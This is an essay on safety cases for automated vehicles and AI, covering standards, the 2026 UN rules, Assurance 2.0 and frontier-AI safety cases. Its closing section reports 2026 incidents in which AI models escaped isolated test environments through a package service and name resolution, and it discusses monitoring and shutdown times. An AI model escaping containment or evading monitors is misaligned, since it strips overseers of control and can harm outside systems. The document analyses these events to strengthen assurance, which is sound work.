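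Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, was balloting on a draft of UL 4600 at the time of the survey. The first edition appeared in April 2020 and the third in March 2023. The standard's main requirement is a safety case. Its definition of a safety case, as quoted in *Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024), closely resembles the one in Adelard's manual. The standard sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no particular technology.

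UL 4600's most useful feature is a long series of prompts about hazards, sensors, machine learning, maintenance and other topics that the developer must consider. They can reveal gaps that an outline case like Adelard's would miss. For example, a prompt may lead a developer to think for the first time about how a vehicle behaves around a road crew. No list of prompts is complete, though, and a developer can respond to one with a weak argument, so UL 4600 also requires an assessment by someone independent of the developers.

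### How the three complaints have fared

The overlap between standards has grown since 2019. The companies' *Safety First for Automated Driving* became the basis of an ISO technical report in 2020. ISO replaced that report in 2025 with ISO/TS 5083, a specification for designing and validating automated driving systems. A developer might now use ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for inadequate performance, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components, and ISO/TS 5083 or UL 4600 for the whole vehicle. Some overlap is justified because these documents have different purposes, but someone has to check that the hazards in one analysis match those in the next.

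The standards bodies did reduce the duplication in risk management. The AI committee's 2023 guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on the general risk standard.

Companies entering the field have more guidance than they did. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, from the University of York, combines patterns for safety arguments with a process for producing the evidence, and *Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* offers strategies and templates drawn from work with the industry. Both explain how to build a safety case, but the Kanagawa group had wanted a single authoritative guide that also surveyed the foundational standards. Newcomers still have to gather this information from several sources.

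ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the most direct response to the complaint about machine learning. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in vehicles. Developers set safety requirements for the component, manage the data through its own life cycle, and write an argument that the component meets its requirements. For YOLO, they would have to state which people and conditions the training pictures needed to cover, then show that the pictures covered them. The document does not give an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians, which would depend on the vehicle and its backups.

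It is also a publicly available specification, and ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification. Both have a lower status than a full international standard. The field once had almost no agreed guidance on machine learning, and it now has provisional guidance.

Some companies now use end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing an action. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked a UN working group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Adelard's outline case relies on separate claims about the vehicle's parts, but most of those parts no longer exist separately in an end-to-end system. The case may therefore have no intermediate claims between one about the whole vehicle and one about a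 very large network.

### What the team asked of regulators

Bloomfield and colleagues wanted an outcome-based approach, in which the depth of assurance matches the risk. A regulator would set the required outcome, such as an acceptable risk to pedestrians, and the developer would choose how to show that the vehicle achieves it. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked regulators to promote open systems dependability, including its accountability arrangements, and to give companies incentives to take part in a transparent system of evaluation.

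In their 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that companies should share data on algorithms, training, benchmarks, incidents and how reliability improves over time, in enough detail for others to analyse independently. They reasoned that there was too little evidence about machine learning for any one company to make up the shortfall. If one operator's cars failed to recognise people in wheelchairs, every other operator would benefit from knowing.

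A company has obvious reasons not to publish its failures, and the team recognised that sharing was a major concern. Security is another reason, because the details that let a researcher check a network can also help an attacker. An attack such as the fast gradient sign method, for instance, needs access to the network's calculations. A sensible compromise would be to publish incidents and mileage but show weights and detailed safety cases only to regulators and vetted researchers. Researchers need the mileage to calculate crash rates, and it is of little use to an attacker.

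### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. They come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that countries such as the United States and China can incorporate into their own law. It was adopted on 24 June, according to Gardner (2026) in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

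Both centre on the safety case. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of the global version requires the manufacturer to present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent audits.

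Several of the other requirements resemble TIGARS recommendations. A manufacturer must describe the roads, weather and traffic for which it designed the system, so it can no longer delay deciding what the vehicle is for. Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. That would have been hard to show for the golf cart tests in ViViD, because their delay grew and their timing varied. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to improve its hazard analysis. The vehicles must record safety data and protect the records from tampering.

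These rules meet only part of the request for openness, since reporting an event to an authority doesn't make it available to other companies or to researchers.

Regulators also want warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two such measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision at the current speeds, on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving and the time scored 0.832. But the records come from human drivers, and an automated car may be able to follow another vehicle safely at a shorter distance than a person could. It may also keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit a cyclist it failed to detect.

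The requirements for driving behaviour are general. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and Sidley found no numerical performance thresholds. The comparison with a human driver is also open to interpretation. Under draft guidance described in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a GlobalAutoRegs listing, each manufacturer explains how it has determined and applied the comparison, and no approach counts as better than the others. If one company compared its crash rate with that of local drivers and another modelled how quickly an alert driver would brake, both vehicles might be approved without anyone knowing which was safer.

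### National rules

Great Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Secretary of State decides whether to authorise it, guided by a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, those principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

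The Act clearly makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and its managers can be liable too. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, which should make it easier for companies to be frank.

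The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to regulations. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had recommended that companies submit a safety case. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering company, proposed the same for low-speed automated vehicles in its *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report*. It recommended a report covering the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the testing and the management system, with an argument that all of this was sufficient. The Department for Transport had commissioned an earlier framework, *Assuring the safety of connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021), from Connected Places Catapult, though Catapult described it as a "thought-piece" without final recommendations. In 2025, the government aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

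In the European Union, the earlier *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set procedures for approving fully automated vehicles. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety concept, validation results and safety management, and the manufacturer reports data from vehicles in use.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with an open-ended argument about unreasonable risk. The road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the UN draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In July it began work on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and it is accepting comments until July 2027.

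China built on the UN draft, and its delegate told the UN working group that the national rules had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The standard, GB 44721:2026, is mandatory for new types of vehicle from July 2027 and for all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

The main documents compare as follows.

| Document | Safety case | Who judges it | Evidence |
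|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Required | Reviewers independent of the developers, often in the same company | Hazard analyses, reviews and tests suited to the integrity level |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer, before release | Analysis of scenarios, simulation, track and road tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | An argument for each AI component | The developer and its assessors | Requirements, records of data and training, tests |
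| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | An argument for the whole driving system | The developer and its assessors | Design, verification, validation and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Required | An independent assessor | Any suitable evidence, with a response to the prompts |
| UN Regulation 185 (2026) | Required | The authority that grants approval | Audits, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring in use |
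| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documents explaining the safety concept | The approval authority | Safety analysis, validation results, data from use |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to regulations | The Secretary of State | Left largely to regulations |

### Are standards still indirect?

The 2019 article predicted that standards would have an "important, yet indirect role" in justifying how these vehicles behave. That fairly describes the role of technical standards under the UN rules. A manufacturer can use compliance with ISO 26262 as evidence that its brakes and computers are unlikely to fail, and records produced under ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence about its training data, but neither is enough to show that the vehicle is safe.

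The prediction fits less well with how regulators have treated the safety case. They have made it a legal requirement, so the rules on its contents directly affect manufacturers. A November 2026 guidance document, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence for each requirement, and is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently. If authorities come to expect the evidence described in ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer that uses another method will have to explain why, much as aircraft developers must when they depart from DO-178C.

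### The case for prescriptive tests

A prescriptive standard tells the manufacturer exactly what the vehicle has to do. UN Regulation 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane, has a rule for when another vehicle cuts in ahead. If the car is closing on the other vehicle at v metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

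The formula assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. If the car has two seconds to spare in a test and still hits the other vehicle, it has clearly failed.

The prescriptive approach makes vehicles easy to compare, because they all take the same test, and it is also likely to be cheaper. A small company could run a fixed set of braking tests with far less effort than a full safety case would need, and an authority could check the results without employing machine learning specialists. HORIBA MIRA advised against this approach mainly because the technology was changing fast and there was no standard method of assurance, a reason that will become weaker as methods settle.

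The results of fixed tests also depend less on who is judging. Under the UN's system, one country's authority assesses the safety case and other countries accept its approval. GlobalAutoRegs records that Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also applied to authorities receiving an approval, and the United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. If that authority is easily persuaded, a vehicle it wrongly approves can be driven in many countries. Two competent authorities could also honestly disagree about the same safety case.

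A goal-based rule does not guarantee deeper thought either. NCC Group, the security company that bought Adelard in 2022, warns in *Goal-based regulation* that "safe enough" can come to mean whatever is easiest to measure. Its example is the comparison with careful and competent human drivers.

A network can learn to pass a fixed test. If regulators had adopted the golf cart team's printed panel as an official test, YOLO would have failed it. A developer could then have added a few hundred pictures of the panel to the training data and passed, without improving how the cart responded to real cars. Regulators can make this harder by varying the tests and keeping some of them secret, though the results would then be less comparable and the tests would cost more.

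Cut-in manoeuvres and emergency stops suit fixed tests because engineers can describe them in speeds and distances. Regulators could require every vehicle to pass a common set of these tests and reserve the safety case for what they can't cover, such as unfamiliar objects, unusual weather and the effects of updates. ISO 22737, a draft in the 2019 survey, already provides performance requirements and test procedures for low-speed automated vehicles on set routes. A golf cart used as a taxi on a private estate is close to the kind of vehicle it covers.

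## Building the argument: the 2021 templates and Assurance 2.0

Under the UN rules, an authority must decide whether a manufacturer's safety case is convincing. The diagram is little help, because a bad argument can have the same boxes and arrows as a good one. Suppose the golf cart's builders had claimed that the cart brakes in time and attached a log of successful simulator runs. The case would look complete, even though the simulator relied on the team's wrong assumptions about how the camera and lidar would behave.

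In its overview of the TIGARS notes, Adelard therefore recommended that structured safety cases put more emphasis on reasoning and evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who works at the American research institute SRI International, set out how to do this in their manifesto, Assurance 2.0. They released it in 2020 and presented it at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in February 2021. They had seen assurance cases work well for traditional systems but poorly for machine learning. They also knew that many developers think assurance slows innovation. They proposed making it stricter so that engineers would see early in a project where to direct their effort.

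### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in the argument is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever the sub-claims are, and inductive if the sub-claims only make it likely. The campus shuttle's case ruled out three kinds of accident. Concluding from this that the shuttle's driving injures nobody is an inductive step, because a passenger could still fall when the shuttle brakes hard.

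Adding the side claim that driving cannot injure anyone in any other way makes the step deductive. The doubt remains, but it is now about the side claim, which needs its own evidence. The example of the falling passenger shows that this claim is false, so the engineers know they have to add a hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps in a finished case to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". While a case is incomplete, engineers can attach "something missing here" as a placeholder side claim.

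Strict reasoning also makes it easier to work out how confident to be in the top claim. If every step is deductive and the supporting claims are independent, engineers can multiply together their confidence in each claim. The result can be much lower than their confidence in any single claim. With twenty claims at 99% each, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% each, it is about 36%.

If the claims may not be independent, engineers can add up their doubts instead. With 1% doubt about each of twenty claims, the total doubt is at most 20%, so confidence that all twenty are true is at least 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this sum for steps that are not deductive, but using it is a mistake unless engineers also add their doubt about the step itself. Otherwise, they would treat a parent claim as certain whenever its sub-claims were certain, even if those sub-claims only made the parent claim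 likely.

### Weighing evidence

A test report often combines a fact with a conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim should be that it passed N tests in succession and had no other failures. A separate step then uses this fact to support a claim about reliability, with a side claim that the statistical model is valid for these tests.

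The wording matters because someone who reported only the golf cart runs after the team had moved the obstacle in the blind spot could truthfully say that the lidar detected the obstacle every time.

Engineers also need to know where the evidence came from. In the Dstl report, Bloomfield and colleagues link a report to a claim by arguing separately that the report purports to show the claim and that it is trustworthy. Support for its trustworthiness might include competent staff, a sound process, and records of exactly which version they tested. Such records matter for YOLOv7, for example, because tests of the original network do not necessarily apply to the traced version that a developer deploys.

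To judge how much a piece of evidence is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely it would be if the claim were true and if the claim were false. They suggest a measure named after John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. For evidence E and claim C, it is

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

where P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result lies between −1 and 1. Zero means that the evidence is equally likely either way, and a negative result counts against the claim.

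Let the claim be that a lidar covers the whole blind spot, and the evidence be that it passes a test. A good lidar passes 90% of the time. If the test places obstacles throughout the blind spot, a faulty lidar might pass only 10% of the time, and the measure is

(0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

If the test uses only the easiest positions, a faulty lidar might pass 60% of the time:

(0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2

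The test log would record a pass in both cases. The table's last column gives the confidence of engineers who were 90% sure of the lidar before the test.

| Positions of the obstacles | Weight of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the blind spot | 0.8 | 98.8% |
| Easiest positions only | 0.2 | 93.1% |

The engineers' final confidence of 93% is high, but the test raised it only slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the measure to decide whether to accept the evidence, and only then use the updated probability as their confidence in the claim.

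Several weak tests can add up to a strong one. Five passes in the easier test would together have a weight of about 0.77 if a faulty lidar had an independent chance of failing each time. If the lidar's only fault is at a position the test never uses, further passes add nothing.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the lidar's failure in the blind spot rebuts the claim that it covers the blind spot. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. The white background around the printed car undercuts the laboratory tests as evidence about real cars.

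Safety engineers have always had such doubts, but they often correct the case without recording what worried them. Bloomfield and Rushby want the doubts and the responses recorded, much as hazards are in a hazard log. Engineers can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case, or examine what remains and consciously accept it as a residual doubt. The case is ready when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion.

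A developer can also have a separate team build a counter-case, which argues the opposite, for example that the cart is not safe. The opposing team has the easier task, since it needs to find only one obstacle that the lidar misses. But a team working on its own may raise doubts that have nothing to do with the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the existing case and treating each of its claims as a possible source of defeaters.

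A similar proposal for advanced AI is to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason to use the term carefully, but they aren't an argument against having a second team look for faults.

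### The templates for Dstl

Bloomfield and colleagues applied these ideas in their 2021 report for Dstl. They wrote mainly for engineers developing autonomous systems for defence, and for the regulators and officials who have to accept the remaining risk. They had in mind a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. Both have only passive defences, such as armour, and the report excludes the ethical and legal issues of autonomous weapons.

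The five templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors that use machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Each template outlines an argument, with a discussion of the evidence it needs and the problems it is likely to meet. The team did not want users simply to fill in blanks.

The team held two workshops to find defeaters, one on requirements in June 2020 and one on sensors and monitors that July. Participants included people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany. None of the defeaters they raised about requirements fell outside the overall case, which the team took as some reassurance about its structure. This reassurance is weak because the participants were reviewing parts of that same structure and may have thought along the same lines.

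The report does not fully cover the role of people, the software and hardware that run the machine learning, or principles such as fairness. The gap on software and hardware is surprising because two of the same authors had found faults in YOLO's code, although they thought largely traditional methods could deal with the problem. The gap on people is more serious. One of the workshop defeaters was that a machine's decision may simply sway the person checking it, and the report leaves the evidence on human factors to future work.

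### One template in full: well-defined requirements

In the overall case, the team argues that the system is acceptably safe because it meets its safety requirements, now and in future. This argument depends on a side claim that meeting the requirements is enough, which the team supports with three claims: the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements could still be incomplete if they omit a hazard, or invalid if they set the required detection rate too low to make the risk tolerable.

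Well-defined requirements must meet accepted quality criteria, such as being unambiguous, consistent, feasible, up to date and testable. The main evidence that they do is a review by suitably qualified people, including some who know how to test machine learning.

Suppose the first draft of a requirement for the transport vehicle reads, "The vehicle shall detect people ahead." The reviewers cannot tell how far ahead, in what light or how reliably, so nobody could write a test for it. They change it to "On roads and short grass in daylight, the vision system shall detect 99.9% of people in the vehicle's path before they are within 15 m." The minutes of the review now serve as evidence for the claim, and the case might appear finished.

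Another criterion is traceability, which means that engineers should be able to follow a requirement back to the need that prompted it and forward to the part of the design that fulfils it. In ordinary software they can point to particular lines of code, but in a neural network they can point only to some training pictures or to the network as a whole. The workshop on requirements therefore recorded a defeater that tracing requirements may be difficult for machine learning components. This defeater is undercutting because the requirement might be met even if nobody can find where.

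The report proposes making up for the missing link with more testing, including new tests after every change, and revising the requirements as the project team learns more. The diagram replaces the defeater with claims that the tests address the requirement and that the requirement clearly states what the system can and cannot detect.

For the transport vehicle, engineers might sort the test pictures by people's posture. If the network detects 99.95% of standing people but only 96% of kneeling people, they could limit the requirement to standing people. They would then need an operating rule that keeps the vehicle away from places where people work on the ground.

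This reduces the doubt without removing it, as Bloomfield and colleagues say of their answers to defeaters generally. The engineers can now rerun the tests by posture whenever somebody retrains the network, but they still cannot show that the network will detect every standing person. The narrower requirement also makes the vehicle less useful, and the official who accepts the risk has to know about the limit. The problem has partly moved to another branch of the case, where the claim that the requirements are complete needs re-examining because somebody may kneel on an ordinary road to tie a bootlace.

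### How strong are the objections?

The probabilities are easy to criticize. In the lidar example, the weight of 0.2 depends on a guess that a faulty lidar would pass 60% of the time. If the true figure is 30%, the weight is 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from all 12 by altering the proposals' own examples.

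Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in most cases engineers should not use numbers. They can rate likelihoods as low, medium or high, or try a range of figures to see which claims matter most. But engineers still need a rule for combining the ratings, and the suggestion that 15 to 25 "highs" might make a "medium" is almost as arbitrary as a number. The measure is most useful for planning a test, because engineers have to consider whether a faulty component would pass. They could also test some lidars with known faults to find out.

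Confirmation bias is harder to remove. Recording defeaters should help, but the people who write the case still choose which doubts to record and decide when they have answered them. A long list of trivial doubts, all resolved, could make a weak case look thorough. Outside reviewers are a better safeguard, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that they usually arrive near the end. A separate team could start work on a counter-case earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby were still planning to evaluate the usefulness of counter-cases in 2021.

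The demand for supporting evidence also has no natural stopping point. If a test report needs evidence that it is trustworthy, that evidence needs support too, and the Dstl report admits that this "could get horribly recursive". The same applies to a panel that looks for defeaters, since somebody may doubt the panel's competence. The team suggests making one general argument for the trustworthiness of evidence across the whole case, and keeping detail in proportion to the doubt. This is sensible but leaves the stopping point to judgement. Every method of assurance has to stop somewhere, and a reviewer can at least see where a written case stopped.

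The most serious objection is that little proof exists that any of this makes systems safer. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers and managers and in research projects, but they give no comparison with other methods. The Dstl team said that its templates had been well received and that the next step was to apply them to a specific vehicle. Neither is evidence that reviewers find more faults this way. A stricter notation also does not rule out what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise and merely confirms what the developer already believed.

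A small experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case, give it to one group of reviewers trained in Assurance 2.0 and another using their usual methods, and count the flaws each group finds. Until then, the best argument for the method is that its individual steps make sense. For example, an engineer doesn't need a trial of the notation to see that an incomplete list of hazards is a problem.

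Adelard's commercial interest makes independent trials more important. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes that engineers write Assurance 2.0 cases in ASCE, Adelard's software. Adelard and SRI also funded the manifesto. A more elaborate method is likely to increase demand for software and training. But both documents are public, and anyone can apply the ideas without buying anything from Adelard.

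### York's alternative

The University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), is more of a procedure. Engineers follow six stages as they develop a component. They define its scope, set its requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces documents that fit into a ready-made argument pattern.

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and concentrates on the machine learning component. The Dstl templates also cover where those requirements come from and how a safety monitor could limit the damage if the component fails. AMLAS is probably more practical for a team facing immediate decisions about its training images, and its developers point to a completed safety case for a network that detects wildfires. The Dstl templates are better at drawing attention to possible flaws in the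 argument, and a developer could use both.

Both have trouble with updates. Under AMLAS, engineers have to repeat the whole process after retraining, as Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). They proposed reassessing only the affected parts of the case and monitoring the assumptions behind it. For example, if developers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor could alert them when a child speaks. The monitor would in effect detect a defeater that the engineers had written down in advance.

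### Software tools and automated searches

Since 2021, Honeywell Aerospace, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas have developed software for Assurance 2.0 in a project called Clarissa, part of a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. If a defeater stands, the tools can carry its effect upwards to every claim that depends on it. The work on automated analysis from 2024 also uses a logic program to examine the meaning of a case.

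Bloomfield's *Assuring Transformative Technologies* describes a trial on a reactor protection system in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission research project. The developers used formal verification to build the system, and the team used Assurance 2.0 and the Clarissa tools to write its assurance case. The regulator's longer-term aim is to find out whether such a system can be trustworthy enough without a different system as a backup. That would be a demanding test of the method, but success would not show that it works for machine learning, because a formally verified protection system is very different from YOLO.

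Looking for defeaters takes time, and researchers have tried using language models to do it. Khakzad and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI model in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested the idea in two case studies and gives the example of a small drone's battery. Models have improved so much since then that these experiments are a poor guide to what models can find now.

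Even a very good model depends on the information people give it. It could suggest that a lidar might have a blind spot, but it could not identify the failure in the golf cart laboratory unless somebody had recorded it. As defeaters become easier to produce, more of the work will be deciding which ones matter. *Defeater Cards* (2026) addresses how to describe and manage defeaters.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

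*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should be able to explain why those models are safe enough to develop or deploy. The idea spread quickly, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Adelard's work had some direct influence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists among its predecessors CAE templates for requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and machine learning sensors, which are the subjects of four of the five Dstl templates.

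*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that criminals could not use a model for serious cyberattacks. One claim was that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, and a defeater cast doubt on whether it would be that fast. Developers could improve the monitoring or accept the delay as a residual doubt. If they accept it, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is to set the doubt aside and weigh the remaining evidence. But that evidence supports only the claim that monitoring detects attacks eventually, so the developers should reword their claim to match. The paper also found no indication of how much weight of evidence is enough, probably because that depends on what the system is for.

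Some safety cases for general-purpose AI have the same weakness that Adelard complained about in 2020. Feakins and colleagues criticise a CAE template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. More broadly, they complain that developers tend to write the case after training, on the basis that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one step.

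The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk during development. They are right about how a safety case should work, but a good definition does not prevent the problem Greenblatt is worried about, which arises when a company under pressure to release a model writes a document arguing for its release.

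OpenAI wants to apply the idea to training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) continue. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, explains the safeguards OpenAI already uses between training and release.

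OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. This approach is close to the dependability view that Bloomfield and Rushby favour.

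An argument that a system is isolated because each known route to the internet is blocked depends on the side claim that the list of routes is complete. That claim needs the most support, and it would have been false in two incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment through an internal service for managing software packages and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI now has its strongest models search continually for ways out, which is in effect an automated search for rebutting defeaters.

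OpenAI also reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the September incident, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35-second figure covers only the time to carry out an order, so a claim that the company can stop a misbehaving model quickly also needs separate evidence of how long it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do.
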